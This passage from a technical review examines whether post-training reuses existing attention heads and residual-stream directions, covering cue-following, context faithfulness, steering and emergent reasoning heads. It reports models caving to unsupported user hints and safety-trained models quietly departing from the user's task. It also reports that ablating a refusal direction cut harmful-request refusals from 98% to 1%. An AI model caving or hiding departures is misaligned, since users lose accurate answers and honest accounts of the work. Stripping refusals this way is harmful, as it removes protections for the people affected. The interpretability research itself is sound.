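Copying the weights of a single head can also have a large effect. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) copies one head's query, key, value and output matrices from a late pretraining checkpoint into the same head at an earlier checkpoint, where the model performed worst on the task. This closed 35% of the performance gap between the checkpoints in a model with 160 million parameters, 68% in one with 410 million and 41% in one with a billion. Both checkpoints come from pretraining rather than post-training, but the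 result shows that copying a head can transfer a new ability when training has changed the head itself.

### Following a hint

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) used several kinds of transplant to study cue-following. A cue is text that points to an answer without giving real evidence for it. For example, a model may answer a multiple-choice question correctly, then switch to option B when the user adds "I think the answer is B." Gupta, Zhang and Jin call this switch caving. Prakhar Gupta is also the first author of the context-faithfulness study by Gupta and Gupta.

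Cue-following resembles context faithfulness in that something in the prompt overrides the answer the model would otherwise have given. But users often want a model to follow a document they supply, while following an unsupported hint is usually a fault. The two behaviours also may not use the same heads.

In three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Gupta and colleagues looked for attention heads that made the model switch from a right answer to a wrong one when the prompt included a misleading cue. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong option, and in others the researchers made it look as if the model had already chosen one. The remaining cues were details about a wrong option that had no bearing on the question, and worked examples with incorrect labels. The researchers replaced the outputs of the top eight heads with those from the same prompt without the cue.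 This restored the right answer in 69% to 92% of the cases where a cue had changed it, while replacing random sets of eight heads restored at most 8%. In Qwen-2.5-14B, replacing the top eight heads restored only 44%, so the effect is spread across more heads in that model.

Gupta and colleagues then tested whether alignment, the post-training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, had built cue-following into these heads. One of the aligned models was Tulu-3-8B-SFT, made by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of Llama-3.1-8B. They copied the query and output weights of six heads from the pretrained Llama into this model. If SFT had taught the heads to follow cues through those weights, restoring the old ones should have made the model follow cues less.

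The copy made little difference. Tulu, the aligned model, gave the cued answer on 80% of the test prompts before the copy and on 81% to 82% after it. In Gemma-2-2b, the rate fell from 100% to between 95% and 99%. The result for Tulu was the same when the researchers copied the key and value weights, which several heads share in this model.

A null result like this could mean that copying weights between these models never has much effect. As a positive control, Gupta and colleagues copied weights from the SFT model into the pretrained one. Copying only the MLP blocks of the first two layers raised the rate of cued answers from 21% to 57%, and copying all of the first 12 layers raised it to 90%. Copying weights can therefore change this behaviour, but the control involved far more weights than the six-head copy and went in the opposite direction, so it doesn't show the smallest change in the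 heads that the first test could have detected.

The six copied heads also still get their input from the aligned model's residual stream. If SFT had changed an earlier layer so that these heads received a stronger signal from the cue, restoring their old weights wouldn't undo that change. So the paper concludes only that the difference in caving doesn't lie in the weights it copied.

The pretrained Llama, with its weights untouched, provides better evidence that the heads could do this before alignment. Gupta and colleagues placed eight ordinary turns of dialogue before each question, which made the model switch to the suggested option on many questions it otherwise answered correctly. Replacing the outputs of the same six heads undid 53% of these switches, compared with an average of 2% for random heads. Most of the effect came from three of the six, which mostly attend to something other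 than the letter of the suggested option.

### Two hundred ordinary examples

Even if the pretrained model already has the heads, it gives the cued answer much less often than the aligned model in a chat. This is partly because pretrained models handle the chat format badly. In that format, four of the six pretrained models tested rarely gave the right answer even without a cue, so they had few right answers to switch from. When the same questions came as plain text, most of them often switched from the right answer to the cued one.

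Prompt format can reverse a comparison between a pretrained model and its aligned version. Four of the six models seemed to cave more after alignment when tested as chats, but three of those four caved less or showed no significant change when tested as plain text. A study comparing pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen on knowledge conflicts would face the same problem, so it would need prompts that both versions can handle.

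Gupta and colleagues next fine-tuned the pretrained Llama for 50 steps on about 200 general assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. The model then gave the cued answer in chat format on 86% to 94% of the test prompts, depending on which 200 examples were used. The full SFT model, trained on 939,000 examples, did so on 80%. Fine-tuning on about 200 code examples instead had nearly the same effect.

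The eight heads from the first experiment came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had tuned separately from the same pretrained model. Replacing their outputs in the models trained on 200 general examples undid 54% to 73% of the switches to a cued answer, while replacing random sets of heads undid at most 3%. The training probably activated an existing mechanism in a format where it had been inactive, since such brief training on data unrelated to cues is unlikely to have built a new one that happened to use the same heads.

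The researchers picked these test prompts because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct caved on them, so the percentages are higher than they would be for ordinary questions. The briefly trained models also answered only 48% to 54% of the questions correctly without a cue, compared with 73% for the full SFT model.

This case shows how post-training could change a behaviour without targeting it. In Gupta and Gupta's control arm, SFT on ordinary question answering also raised the update rate, though only slightly. It could have activated existing heads in a similar way, but the starting checkpoint had already gone through extensive assistant training, so there may have been little left to activate.

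### Swapping attention patterns between DPO and RL

The last stage of training for Tulu 3 and for OLMo 2, another family of open models, is reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check. Their developers released both the final checkpoint and the one from just before this stage, after DPO. Gupta and colleagues measured how much a cue raised the probability of the wrong option it pointed to, which they call susceptibility. Susceptibility rose from the DPO checkpoint to the final one in 12 of 13 tests, and 11 of these rises were significant after correction for multiple tests. The rises were modest. On one set of graded cues, they were .075 in Tulu-3-8B and .074 in OLMo-2-7B.

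To find where the rise came from, the researchers swapped attention patterns between the two checkpoints. A head's pattern is the set of numbers $A_{ij}$ in the formula for its output, which determine how much each token reads from each earlier one. They ran the RL checkpoint on a prompt, recorded the patterns, and ran the DPO checkpoint on the same prompt with those patterns in place of its own. They did this for every head in six middle layers. The DPO checkpoint still used its own weights for everything else, including what each head carried from the tokens it read. They also gave the RL checkpoint the DPO patterns.

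The result is the fraction of the difference between the checkpoints that the swap moves:

$$M = \frac{S_{\text{swapped}} - S_{\text{own}}}{S_{\text{donor}} - S_{\text{own}}}$$

Here $S_{\text{own}}$ is the susceptibility of the checkpoint that receives the patterns, $S_{\text{donor}}$ is that of the checkpoint that supplies them, and $S_{\text{swapped}}$ is the receiving checkpoint's susceptibility after the swap. As a made-up example, suppose the DPO checkpoint has a susceptibility of .30 and the RL checkpoint has .37. If giving the DPO checkpoint the RL checkpoint's patterns raises its susceptibility to .35, then $M$ is .05/.07, or about .71.

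For suggested answers, $M$ was .72 and .73 in the two directions for Tulu and .61 and .62 for OLMo. These estimates come from only 57 questions for Tulu and 54 for OLMo, but every confidence interval excluded zero. Answers to questions without a cue stayed correct.

### The controls that failed and the ones that passed

Replacing the patterns in any six layers might disturb a model enough to change its answers, so Gupta and colleagues also swapped patterns in other layers as controls. They decided in advance that swapping the six middle layers had to move the difference more than twice as far as swapping any control set that avoided both those layers and the layers with "reader" heads. Reader heads attend mainly to the letter of the suggested option.

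Tulu failed this test because two of the random control sets moved .63 to .74 of the difference, as much as the middle layers did. Both sets included layer 17, which contains the most important of the heads that help produce the cued answer without attending mainly to its letter. The researchers noticed layer 17's role only after seeing this result.

They then specified a second set of controls that also avoided layer 17. They drew 20 random sets of six layers for each model family and swapped them in both directions, for a total of 80 tests. $M$ stayed between −.3 and .3 in every test, which counted as no transfer under their rules. Swapping layer 17 alone moved .64 to .68 of Tulu's difference, and swapping it together with the middle layers moved .88 to .89.

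The second set of controls rules out the possibility that any large swap would have had the same effect. It doesn't establish the original claim that the middle layers were special in Tulu, because the researchers excluded the layer that had contradicted that claim and tested the new controls on the same questions. The evidence supports the broader claim that the difference passes through a region that includes the middle layers and layer 17. The paper acknowledges this and lists 13 preset rules that its results did not meet. It also says that the researchers kept their rules in a project log without external timestamps.

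A test on two other kinds of cue gave similar results. The swap moved .48 to .78 of the difference in the three cases where the difference was measurable. One random control in Tulu moved .47 of the difference, which again broke a rule set in advance.

Swapping attention between models also transfers the effects of changes in earlier layers, as activation patching does. When Gupta and colleagues transferred only the queries, they moved 54 to 57% of the difference in OLMo and 46 to 50% in Tulu. But this doesn't show whether reinforcement learning changed the query weights in the middle layers or an earlier layer that supplies their input.

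The swap separates where the heads read from what they carry, which patching a head's whole output can't do. But it also moved much of the difference through layers below the reader heads. Scaling only the reader heads' own attention to the cue moved none of the difference in Tulu and about 36% in OLMo. Someone who compares the most important heads before and after reinforcement learning could therefore find the same heads and miss much of what changed.

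### The missing test for context faithfulness

Nobody appears to have published this kind of transplant for context-faithfulness training. Gupta and Gupta base their case for reuse on removing heads and on steering with a direction from the starting checkpoint. They acknowledge that a stable set of heads doesn't rule out new computation elsewhere.

The closest experiment is in *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), which applies cross-model patching to contradictory facts within a model's memory. It continues pretraining two copies of one model on invented biographies. The first copy trains on one biography of each person, and the second trains on that biography and another that contradicts it. The study then patches activations from the first copy into the second. Both competing answers come from training, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model follows its prompt.

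The test for context faithfulness would be fairly simple to run. A researcher would take the starting checkpoint's top eight conflict heads, record the outputs of those same heads in the DPO-trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, and patch them into the starting checkpoint on the same prompts. The researcher would then measure how much of DPO's increase in the logit difference the patch reproduces. Choosing the heads from the starting checkpoint would avoid mixing old heads with new ones, as the patch in Goat did. Patching random sets of eight heads would show how much any patch changes the logit difference. Patching in outputs from a GRPO model, whose behaviour hardly changed, should have very little effect.

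If patching the heads' outputs reproduced most of DPO's gain, copying the same heads' weights would help show whether DPO had changed the heads themselves or their inputs. If neither patching the outputs nor copying the weights reproduced the gain, it would have to come from other heads, the MLP blocks, or a change in how later layers respond to the same outputs.

Conversely, patching the eight heads' outputs from the starting checkpoint into the DPO model would test whether the gain disappears without their new outputs. Running the eight heads alone, as Prakash and colleagues ran their circuit, would be much less informative because the eight are not a full circuit. With the other 328 heads averaged out, the model would probably fail at the task whether or not DPO had reused the eight.

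## Testing whether both models use the same internal direction

Two models can depend on the same attention heads while those heads write different things into the residual stream, so researchers compare directions as well as heads. They estimate the vector that separates runs where the model follows the context from runs where it follows its memory. They then compare this vector before and after training, and add it to or subtract it from either model's activations.

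### A knob learned from explicit instructions

Minder and colleagues built pairs of prompts that share a false passage and a question and differ only in the instruction, which is either to use only the context or to ignore it. A model gets credit for a pair only if it gives the context answer under the first instruction and the memorised answer under the second, so a model that always follows the context scores 0%. After fine-tuning on 2,048 examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 95%.

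They then looked for the layers that process the instruction. They could switch the answer by copying just the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 from a run with one instruction into a run with the other. In the switch from memory to context, the context answer stayed improbable until after layer 24, so the earlier layers probably carry the instruction rather than the answer.

At layer 16 they learned a single direction, a vector $u$ of length 1. For two runs $s$ and $t$ with opposite instructions, they replaced only the component of $t$'s residual stream that lies along $u$:

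$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t + (u \cdot h_s - u \cdot h_t)\,u$$

They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted $u$ until this replacement made run $t$ give run $s$'s answer. They then removed the written instruction and steered the model by setting the component along $u$ to 6 for answers from the context or −6 for answers from memory. The fine-tuned model got 83% of pairs right with only this one number changed in one layer.

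The same direction also worked in models that had not been fine-tuned on this task. When steered, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without the fine-tuning got 73% of pairs right, far more than with written instructions. The pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, with ten worked examples in its prompt, also did better with steering than with written instructions, and it outperformed the steered fine-tuned model. The pretrained model's result is the best evidence so far that something relevant to knowledge conflicts existed before any post-training.

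Without the worked examples, the steered pretrained model scored 0%. Minder and colleagues attribute this to the model not having been trained to follow instructions. They also used a chat format for every model, which pretrained models often handle badly, so the 0% is weak evidence against a shared direction.

The other failure, which is more relevant to reuse, occurred when they fine-tuned the pretrained model on the task. Steering became relatively ineffective, even though the same direction had worked well before fine-tuning. They suggest that this model's weights had moved furthest from those of the model in which they learned $u$. Training a model for a behaviour can apparently make it less responsive to a direction that used to control that behaviour.

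Across Llama versions, task accuracy correlated at .908 with how far apart the two instructions pushed the component along $u$. Minder and colleagues found comparable directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B, though they had to learn a separate one for each model family.

### Comparing directions across training

Minder and colleagues found their direction after fine-tuning and tested it in earlier models. Gupta and Gupta work forwards, estimating a direction in the starting checkpoint before any of their training. The direction is a difference in means:

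$$d = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C} h_i - \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} h_i$$

$C$ is the set of items on which the checkpoint followed the context, $M$ is the set on which it followed memory, and $h_i$ is the residual stream at the last position of the prompt. For the 1.5B model, $h_i$ comes from layer 21 of 28, where a probe separating the two sets had the largest advantage over the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels.

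Since $d$ is calculated without searching for a vector that changes the output, checking whether it affects answers is a real test. But $C$ and $M$ contain different questions, whereas Minder and colleagues kept the question fixed within each pair. If the model follows memory mostly on questions about famous people, for instance, $d$ will partly represent fame. The fame part could survive training and make the two models' directions look alike for reasons unrelated to context faithfulness.

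Gupta and Gupta repeated the estimate in the trained models and compared the directions by cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. At 1.5B, the starting direction had cosines of .915 to .984 with the directions from four trained arms. In the larger Qwen models and Llama, the cosines were between .942 and .987. Two random vectors with 1,536 entries would almost always have a cosine between −.1 and .1. Even a second direction, which they estimated from whether the prompt contained any context, had a cosine of only .146 with $d$.

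The pretrained and post-trained models' directions do not always have a high cosine similarity. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B with its post-trained versions on two other behaviours. The direction that separates true statements from false ones was very similar in all of them. Adding the pretrained model's direction to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed its true-or-false judgements about as well as adding Instruct's own direction did.

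The pretrained model's direction for refusing harmful requests had a very low cosine similarity with the post-trained models' directions and transferred badly. Removing Instruct's own refusal direction reduced its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the pretrained model's direction left them at 95%.

Du and colleagues also conclude that refusal directions transfer backwards, from post-trained models to pretrained ones, much better than forwards. This weakens Minder and colleagues' argument from backward transfer, because a model can respond to a later model's direction without having used that direction. Gupta and Gupta's forward test avoids this problem, but their extra training started from an instruction-tuned model and was much lighter than full post-training, so we expect their directions to change less than Du and colleagues' did.

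### The direction during DPO training

Gupta and Gupta also measured the direction at five points during DPO. On ConFiQA, the update rate (the share of decided answers that follow the context) rose from .577 to .932 by step 160 of 800 and to .961 by the end, so about 92% of the gain came in the first fifth of training. The direction's cosine similarity with the original was .980 at step 160 and .968 at step 800.

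They consider this consistent with training that amplifies an existing signal. The timing alone doesn't favour that explanation, because most of the small change in direction also came in the first 160 steps. The small size of the turn does support reuse. A cosine of .980 is a turn of about 11 degrees, and .968 is about 15.

Some of the difference between the two models' directions may be noise in the estimate. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, estimated a related direction in Qwen2.5-7B ten times, each time from a random half of their facts. The estimates had an average pairwise cosine of .96, even though the model was the same each time.

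But the cosine compares only orientation, so it doesn't show whether DPO moved the model's activations further along the direction, as amplification would require, or added other signals elsewhere. Gupta and Gupta have some evidence that more than one direction matters. They pushed the model along either $d$ or the context-presence direction while removing the other from the residual stream, and the push still had a clear effect in three of four tests. Even with a stable $d$, DPO could therefore have changed activations along at least one other direction that affects the same behaviour.

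### Steering with the starting checkpoint's direction

To test whether the direction affects answers, Gupta and Gupta added or subtracted it at the last position while the model generated text. The dose is the length of the added vector, with a minus sign for subtraction. The average residual vector in Qwen has a length of about 104, so a dose of 20 is about a fifth of that and 50 is about half. They repeated each test with a random vector of the same length.

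| Model | Layer | Dose | Score with the direction | Score with a random direction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint, 1.5B | 21 | +20 | .569 | .460 | +.109 |
| DPO, 1.5B | 21 | −50 | .425 | .701 | −.276 |
| SFT on conflicts, 1.5B | 21 | −50 | .267 | .672 | −.405 |
| DPO, Qwen2.5-3B | 22 | −50 | .493 | .655 | −.162 |
| DPO, Qwen2.5-7B | 18 | −62 | .526 | .701 | −.175 |
| DPO, Llama-3.2-3B | 15 | −13 | .595 | .792 | −.196 |
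| DPO, Llama-3.2-3B | 21 | −13 | .780 | .798 | −.018 |

The differences come from unrounded scores. Adding the direction also raised the score in the 7B starting checkpoint, by .096 more than adding a random direction did. All these tests use ConFiQA questions, and each model's frozen known set (the items it answers from memory, fixed before the intervention) has only 131 to 168 items. The +.109 in the first row is 15 of 137 items. Even so, every difference except the last is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

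The score is the share of all known items on which the output contains the context answer and not the memorised one. It replaces the update rate, which leaves undecided answers out of the denominator and so can stay almost the same when an intervention turns context answers into undecided ones. Suppose that with a random direction a model gives 66 context answers, 14 memorised answers and 20 undecided ones. With the grounding direction subtracted, it gives 50, 11 and 39. The update rate only falls from 66/80 = .825 to 50/61 = .820, although the model gives 16 fewer context answers.

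This happened in Gupta and Gupta's data. They first measured one effect of subtraction as −.040, but it became −.162 when they divided by a fixed set of items. A similar error arises if researchers check what the model knows during the intervention, because the set of known items then changes with the dose.

A fixed denominator still doesn't show what replaced the lost context answers. In the 1.5B DPO model, the share of undecided items, where the model gave neither answer or mentioned both, was .41 with the direction subtracted and .27 with a random direction subtracted. If those shares refer to the same items as the scores, memorised answers rose from about .03 to .17, so only about half of the lost context answers were replaced by memorised ones and the rest became undecided.

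Word matching is also less reliable on these outputs. With the direction subtracted, a model sometimes named the context answer without committing to it.

### How much of the DPO gain steering reproduces

If DPO works by amplifying the direction, adding it to the starting checkpoint should reproduce part of the gain without any training. Gupta and Gupta express this as a recovery ratio, which at a dose of 30 is

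$$\frac{m_{\text{steered}} - m_{\text{start}}}{m_{\text{DPO}} - m_{\text{start}}} = \frac{.584 - .467}{.759 - .467} = \frac{.117}{.292} = .40$$

where each $m$ is the score on the same 137 items. In counts, the starting checkpoint followed the context on 64 items, the steered one on 80 and the DPO model on 104, so steering recovered 16 of the 40 items that DPO gained.

A dose of 30 also changes the model in other ways. Gupta and Gupta measured the shift in its next-token probabilities as a KL divergence of .170, above the limit of .1 set in earlier work on steering refusals. At a dose of 20, the largest they tested that passed all their checks, the KL divergence was .076. Scores on two general knowledge and science tests changed by no more than about one standard error, so there was no sign of broad damage. The closed-book score barely moved either, so the model could still produce its memorised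 answers but had changed which source it used.

At that dose, 14 items switched to the context and none switched away, so the recovery was 14/40, or 35%. This figure is imprecise, since three fewer switches would have made it 27.5%.

Steering adds one fixed vector at one layer, while DPO can adjust every layer and produce a different change for each prompt. Steering would probably fall short even if DPO had built no new circuits, so the missing 65% isn't evidence that it did.

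A 35% recovery also doesn't show that DPO works by the same mechanism. Gupta and Gupta tried a prompt that attributes the passage to someone called Bob and asks for the answer in Bob's opinion. This prompt raised the score to .555, which is 30% of DPO's gain by the same formula. Both results show that the starting checkpoint could already follow the context more often than it did. Identifying what DPO changed requires intervening on the DPO model.

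Too much steering can lower the score. In the 1.5B checkpoint, it fell from .584 at a dose of 30 to .562 at 40. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports a sharper decline for a different behaviour, in which safety-trained models depart from the user's task without saying so. Steering raised faithfulness to the task from 76% to 93% on 100 selected examples, but in a separate dose test the benefit collapsed at about twice the best dose.

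### What subtraction removes

Gupta and Gupta describe subtracting the direction as suppressing the gains from DPO and conflict SFT. But it may reduce context following in general, including what the model could already do before that training.

The conflict SFT result suggests that it does. The starting checkpoint's score was .467, so removing only the gain should have brought the SFT model down to about that level. Its score fell to .267. The DPO model fell to .425, which is also slightly below the starting level. (These comparisons are approximate because each model has its own known set.)

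The obvious control is to subtract the same vector from the starting checkpoint, but Gupta and Gupta don't report doing this. The table shows why this control matters, using their rounded scores for DPO and invented scores for the starting checkpoint after subtraction.

| | Starting checkpoint | DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | .47 | .76 | .29 |
| After subtraction, if it mainly removes the gain | .40 | .43 | .03 |
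| After subtraction, if it lowers both models equally | .14 | .43 | .29 |

The DPO score is the same in the last two rows, so testing the DPO model alone can't distinguish them. In the last row, DPO keeps its entire advantage after the subtraction, so the gain would have to come from something else. Scores near zero would make this comparison unreliable because they can't fall much further. The difference between the two answers' logits would therefore be a better measure.

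A more precise test would remove only what DPO added along the direction. The researcher would run both models on the same prompt, then set the DPO model's component along $d$ to its value in the starting checkpoint:

$$h'_{\text{DPO}} = h_{\text{DPO}} + (\hat{d} \cdot h_{\text{start}} - \hat{d} \cdot h_{\text{DPO}})\,\hat{d}$$

Here $\hat{d}$ is $d$ scaled to length 1. Minder and colleagues make this replacement between two prompts, while this test makes it between two models. If the replacement removed the gain, the gain would depend on the change along $d$. Otherwise, DPO would have produced the gain some other way.

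The existing subtraction results still support a weaker claim, that neither DPO nor SFT fully replaced the old direction with a different signal. The trained models' later layers respond strongly to a direction that Gupta and Gupta estimated before training.

### Layers and random controls

In Llama-3.2-3B, subtracting the direction worked at layer 15 but had almost no effect at layer 21, where it had worked in the 1.5B Qwen model. The source may already be determined by layer 21, so a signal there could reflect the choice without affecting it. Minder and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the layers they identified as processing the instruction end at layer 16 in a larger Llama model. Failure at one layer is therefore poor evidence that training built a new direction.

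Trying many layers creates the opposite risk, that one may appear to work by chance. For the 3B Qwen model, Gupta and Gupta tested every layer against random directions and split the items in half to check that the result held in both halves. In Llama, the p-value at layer 15 was 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, which would remain significant after a correction for testing several dozen layers.

Llama also needed a smaller dose. Its residual vectors average only 27 in length, so a dose of 50 would have been nearly twice as long as the vector it altered. Doses around that size badly damaged Llama's output.

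The random directions are a fairly weak control. They rule out that any change of the same size would work, but a random vector seldom points along anything the model uses. Shih and colleagues built stronger controls by taking the difference between two real activations and removing the component along the direction being tested. Their direction had 18 times the effect of the best such control in Qwen2.5-7B, but only 2.9 times in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.2 times in OLMo-2-7B, even though random directions had almost no effect in any of the three models. Gupta and Gupta's results might also look less specific against such controls.

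### Whether the unaltered model uses the direction

Steering along a direction can change a model's answer even if the model never uses that direction on its own. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a tiny network that turns an input $x$ into three internal values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The second value is always 0, so the output is always $x$ and comes entirely from the third value. The first value has no effect on the output.

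The input 1 gives the internal values $(1, 0, 1)$, and the input 3 gives $(3, 0, 3)$. Suppose the first run's component along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ is replaced with the second run's. The first two values add up to 1 in the first run and 3 in the second, so the patch adds half the difference to each, which gives $(2, 1, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \times 1 + 1 = 3$, the same as for the input 3, even though the third value, which normally carries the input, is still 1. The patch changed the output by using a difference in the first value, which has no effect on the output, to activate the second, which is normally inactive.

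Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small, in a task where the model names who receives an object. They learned a direction inside an MLP block and patched it between prompts, which removed 47% of the model's preference for the right name. Patching the entire block removed none of it. When they dropped the part of the direction that couldn't affect the output, the patch removed only 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with its effect falling only from 141% to 128% (over 100% means the preference reversed on average).

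They argue that directions in the residual stream are less prone to this illusion, which makes it less of a concern for both studies of knowledge conflicts. The risk is greater for Minder and colleagues, because they optimised their direction to change the answer. Gupta and Gupta used averages instead of optimisation, but subtracting a vector half as long as the residual stream could still push the model into a state it never normally reaches.

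Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet Makelov and colleagues' definition, and that the cases found in practice result from how Makelov's team trained and evaluated the directions. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the suspect direction would become the genuine one if the tiny network were described in rotated coordinates. The dispute matters less if researchers can show that the direction's ordinary variation affects answers.

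Shih and colleagues test this by swapping only values that occur naturally. Their prompts make the same false claim with more or less authority, such as "The grass is definitely purple" or "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple". They estimate a direction for authority from prompts with true claims. Then, at eight layers, they swap the components along that direction between strong and weak versions of a false claim.

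They report that the swaps close 68% of the difference in context following in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo. But this measure adds the effects of swapping both ways, so a perfect result would be 200%. On average, each swap closed 34% of the difference in Qwen, 28% in Llama and 15% in OLMo. The models seem to use this internal direction, but it accounts for less than half of the difference.

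Gupta and Gupta's evidence on ordinary variation is weaker. The starting checkpoint's component along $d$ predicted which items DPO would switch to the context with a score of .636, where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The difference in log probability between the two answers scored .718, and adding the component along $d$ hardly improved that prediction.

A direction may also work on only some questions. Shih and colleagues estimated one from questions about colours and used it to swap values on questions about what objects are made of. It closed 8.5% of the difference, compared with 57% for a direction estimated from the questions about materials. Minder and colleagues' direction worked more broadly, including on multi-step questions and arithmetic. Gupta and Gupta ran their steering tests only on ConFiQA, the source of the DPO training pairs, so their results don't show whether the same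 direction accounts for DPO's smaller gain on CounterFact.

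## When post-training adds heads or changes their connections

Several studies report that after post-training, a model relies on attention heads it hardly used before or connects its old heads differently, so reuse is not a general rule. None of these studies trained a model to follow its context over its memory, so their relevance here depends on how closely their training and methods resemble those used for context faithfulness.

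### New heads after training on mathematics

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) make the strongest claim. In *Thinking Sparks!*, they study models that solve competition mathematics problems by writing out long chains of reasoning, and report that some heads that were negligible in the base model became critical after post-training. Their main baseline is Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematical version of the small Qwen model with the same 336 heads. They compared it with a distilled model from DeepSeek, trained to imitate the written reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They also trained the baseline themselves, with SFT on worked solutions and with GRPO on two sets of problems.

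For each model, the researchers used a gradient method to score every edge, kept the 5,000 highest-scoring edges, removed any of those that fell below a fixed threshold, and listed the heads that remained. The baseline's circuit had 56 heads. They call a head "emergent" if it appears in the trained model's circuit but not in the baseline's.

| Training | Emergent heads | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | Mostly in early and middle layers |
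| SFT on worked solutions | 34 | About half appear in the first 100 steps, and most of them stay |
| GRPO on the same problems | 19 | Heads enter and leave the circuit as the reward rises and falls |
| GRPO on school-level word problems | 20 | Heads enter and leave here too |

About two-thirds of the baseline's heads stayed in the circuit after distillation, so Park and colleagues describe the new heads as extending the old circuit rather than replacing it. This is consistent with the arithmetic models Goat and FLoat, whose circuits grew to 175 heads. Distillation kept roughly 37 old heads and added 32, which gives a Jaccard index of about .42. That is between the cut-offs of .3 and .6 that Pandere and colleagues set for low and high overlap, so distillation would count as neither gating nor rewiring under their rule.

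The difference between SFT and GRPO is less consistent than it looks in the table. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, GRPO also activated many more heads after step 500, spread over the early and middle layers. Park and colleagues suggest that this model was initially weaker at mathematics, so GRPO had to improve more skills at once.

Adding more heads also didn't mean a larger improvement. SFT added the most heads but introduced more errors than it fixed. GRPO on word problems added far fewer, and it raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 56% to about 67% within its first 200 steps.

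### Whether those heads were new

The search compares a clean prompt with a corrupted one. For the baseline, Park and colleagues used a clean prompt containing the opening of a conventional answer, such as "To solve this problem, we'll", and a corrupted prompt containing the opening of a reasoning model's answer, such as "Okay, so I have this problem". They reversed these roles for the trained models, so the two searches measure different things. A head that helps the model continue in the reasoning style could already have been in the baseline and still have appeared only in the trained model's circuit. Running both searches on the baseline alone would show how many heads "emerge" without further training.

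Another result in the same paper suggests that the number could be large. Qwen3-8B has a prompt template that turns explicit reasoning on or off. Its circuit contained many more heads with reasoning off than with reasoning on, although the weights were identical.

The fixed cut-offs cause a further problem, because a head just below the threshold counts as absent and a slight rise in its score makes it emergent. Heads that hover around the threshold would enter and leave the circuit much as they did under GRPO. Park and colleagues also use a continuous measure of how each head's share of the total importance, $I$, changed:

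$$E = \frac{I_{\text{after}} - I_{\text{before}}}{I_{\text{after}} + I_{\text{before}}}$$

The denominator also includes a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. This measure emphasises relative change. A head whose share rises from .0001 to .0009 scores .80, while one that rises from .05 to .09 scores only .29. The measure also uses the scores left after thresholding, so a head that has just crossed the threshold can score close to 1. The reported agreement between this measure and the list of emergent heads is therefore not independent confirmation.

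Removing heads is a better test, but the results were inconsistent. In the distilled 1.5B model, zeroing five to ten emergent heads lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition with 30 problems, from 30.0% to 26.6%, or about one problem. On another competition, the AMC, it lowered accuracy from 66.2% to 59.0%, but zeroing heads found only in the baseline's circuit lowered it further, to 53.0%. In the distilled 7B model, zeroing emergent heads raised the AIME score from 40.0% to 53.3%. When Park and colleagues replaced heads with their averages instead, removing five emergent heads lowered the 1.5B model's AMC score from about 60% to about 50%, and so did removing five old ones. They compared the emergent heads with heads from other circuits rather than with random ones, so it is hard to know how much removing any group of that size would lower accuracy.

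Removing about ten of the heads that had emerged during SFT had the largest effect, reducing accuracy to almost zero on all three benchmarks tested. But the accuracies listed for the intact model (13.3%, 38.5% and 56.0%) are those of the baseline before SFT, so Park and colleagues appear to have removed the heads from the baseline. If they did, the baseline already depended on these heads and the search had missed them.

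The GRPO heads were also active before training. Halving their output in the baseline model raised its MATH score from 56.0% to 63.0% and lowered its AIME score from 13.3% to 3.3%. The study is good evidence that training changes which heads score highly on reasoning prompts, but it doesn't show that those heads had no role before.

The prompt problem doesn't affect Gupta and Gupta's results, because they use the same kind of conflict prompt for every model when they remove heads. They also trained their models much more lightly than Park and colleagues, who made five passes over long solutions in a style the baseline rarely used. New heads seem more likely to appear after training like Park and colleagues'. Faithfulness training that taught a model to reason at length about its documents might resemble theirs more closely than Gupta and Gupta's.

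### SFT and reinforcement learning on science questions

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* reports a much larger turnover of heads in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was also one of Gupta and Gupta's starting checkpoints. The study fine-tuned it on science questions with SFT, then trained the SFT model further with a variant of GRPO. It searched for heads by learning a number $m_h$ between 0 and 1 for each head, which mixes the head's outputs on two prompts:

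$$\tilde{a}_h = (1 - m_h)\,a_h^{\text{base}} + m_h\,a_h^{\text{source}}$$

Here $a_h^{\text{base}}$ is the head's output on the original prompt and $a_h^{\text{source}}$ is its output on an altered one, such as one with a different molecule in the question. The search adjusts the numbers so that the model gives the altered prompt's answer, and a penalty on their sum favors using fewer heads. The heads whose numbers end near 1 form the circuit.

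In the starting checkpoint, this circuit had 297 of the model's 576 heads (51.6%). The SFT model's circuit had about 265 heads and included 52% of the original heads. The circuit after reinforcement learning had about 296 and included 68% of the original heads.

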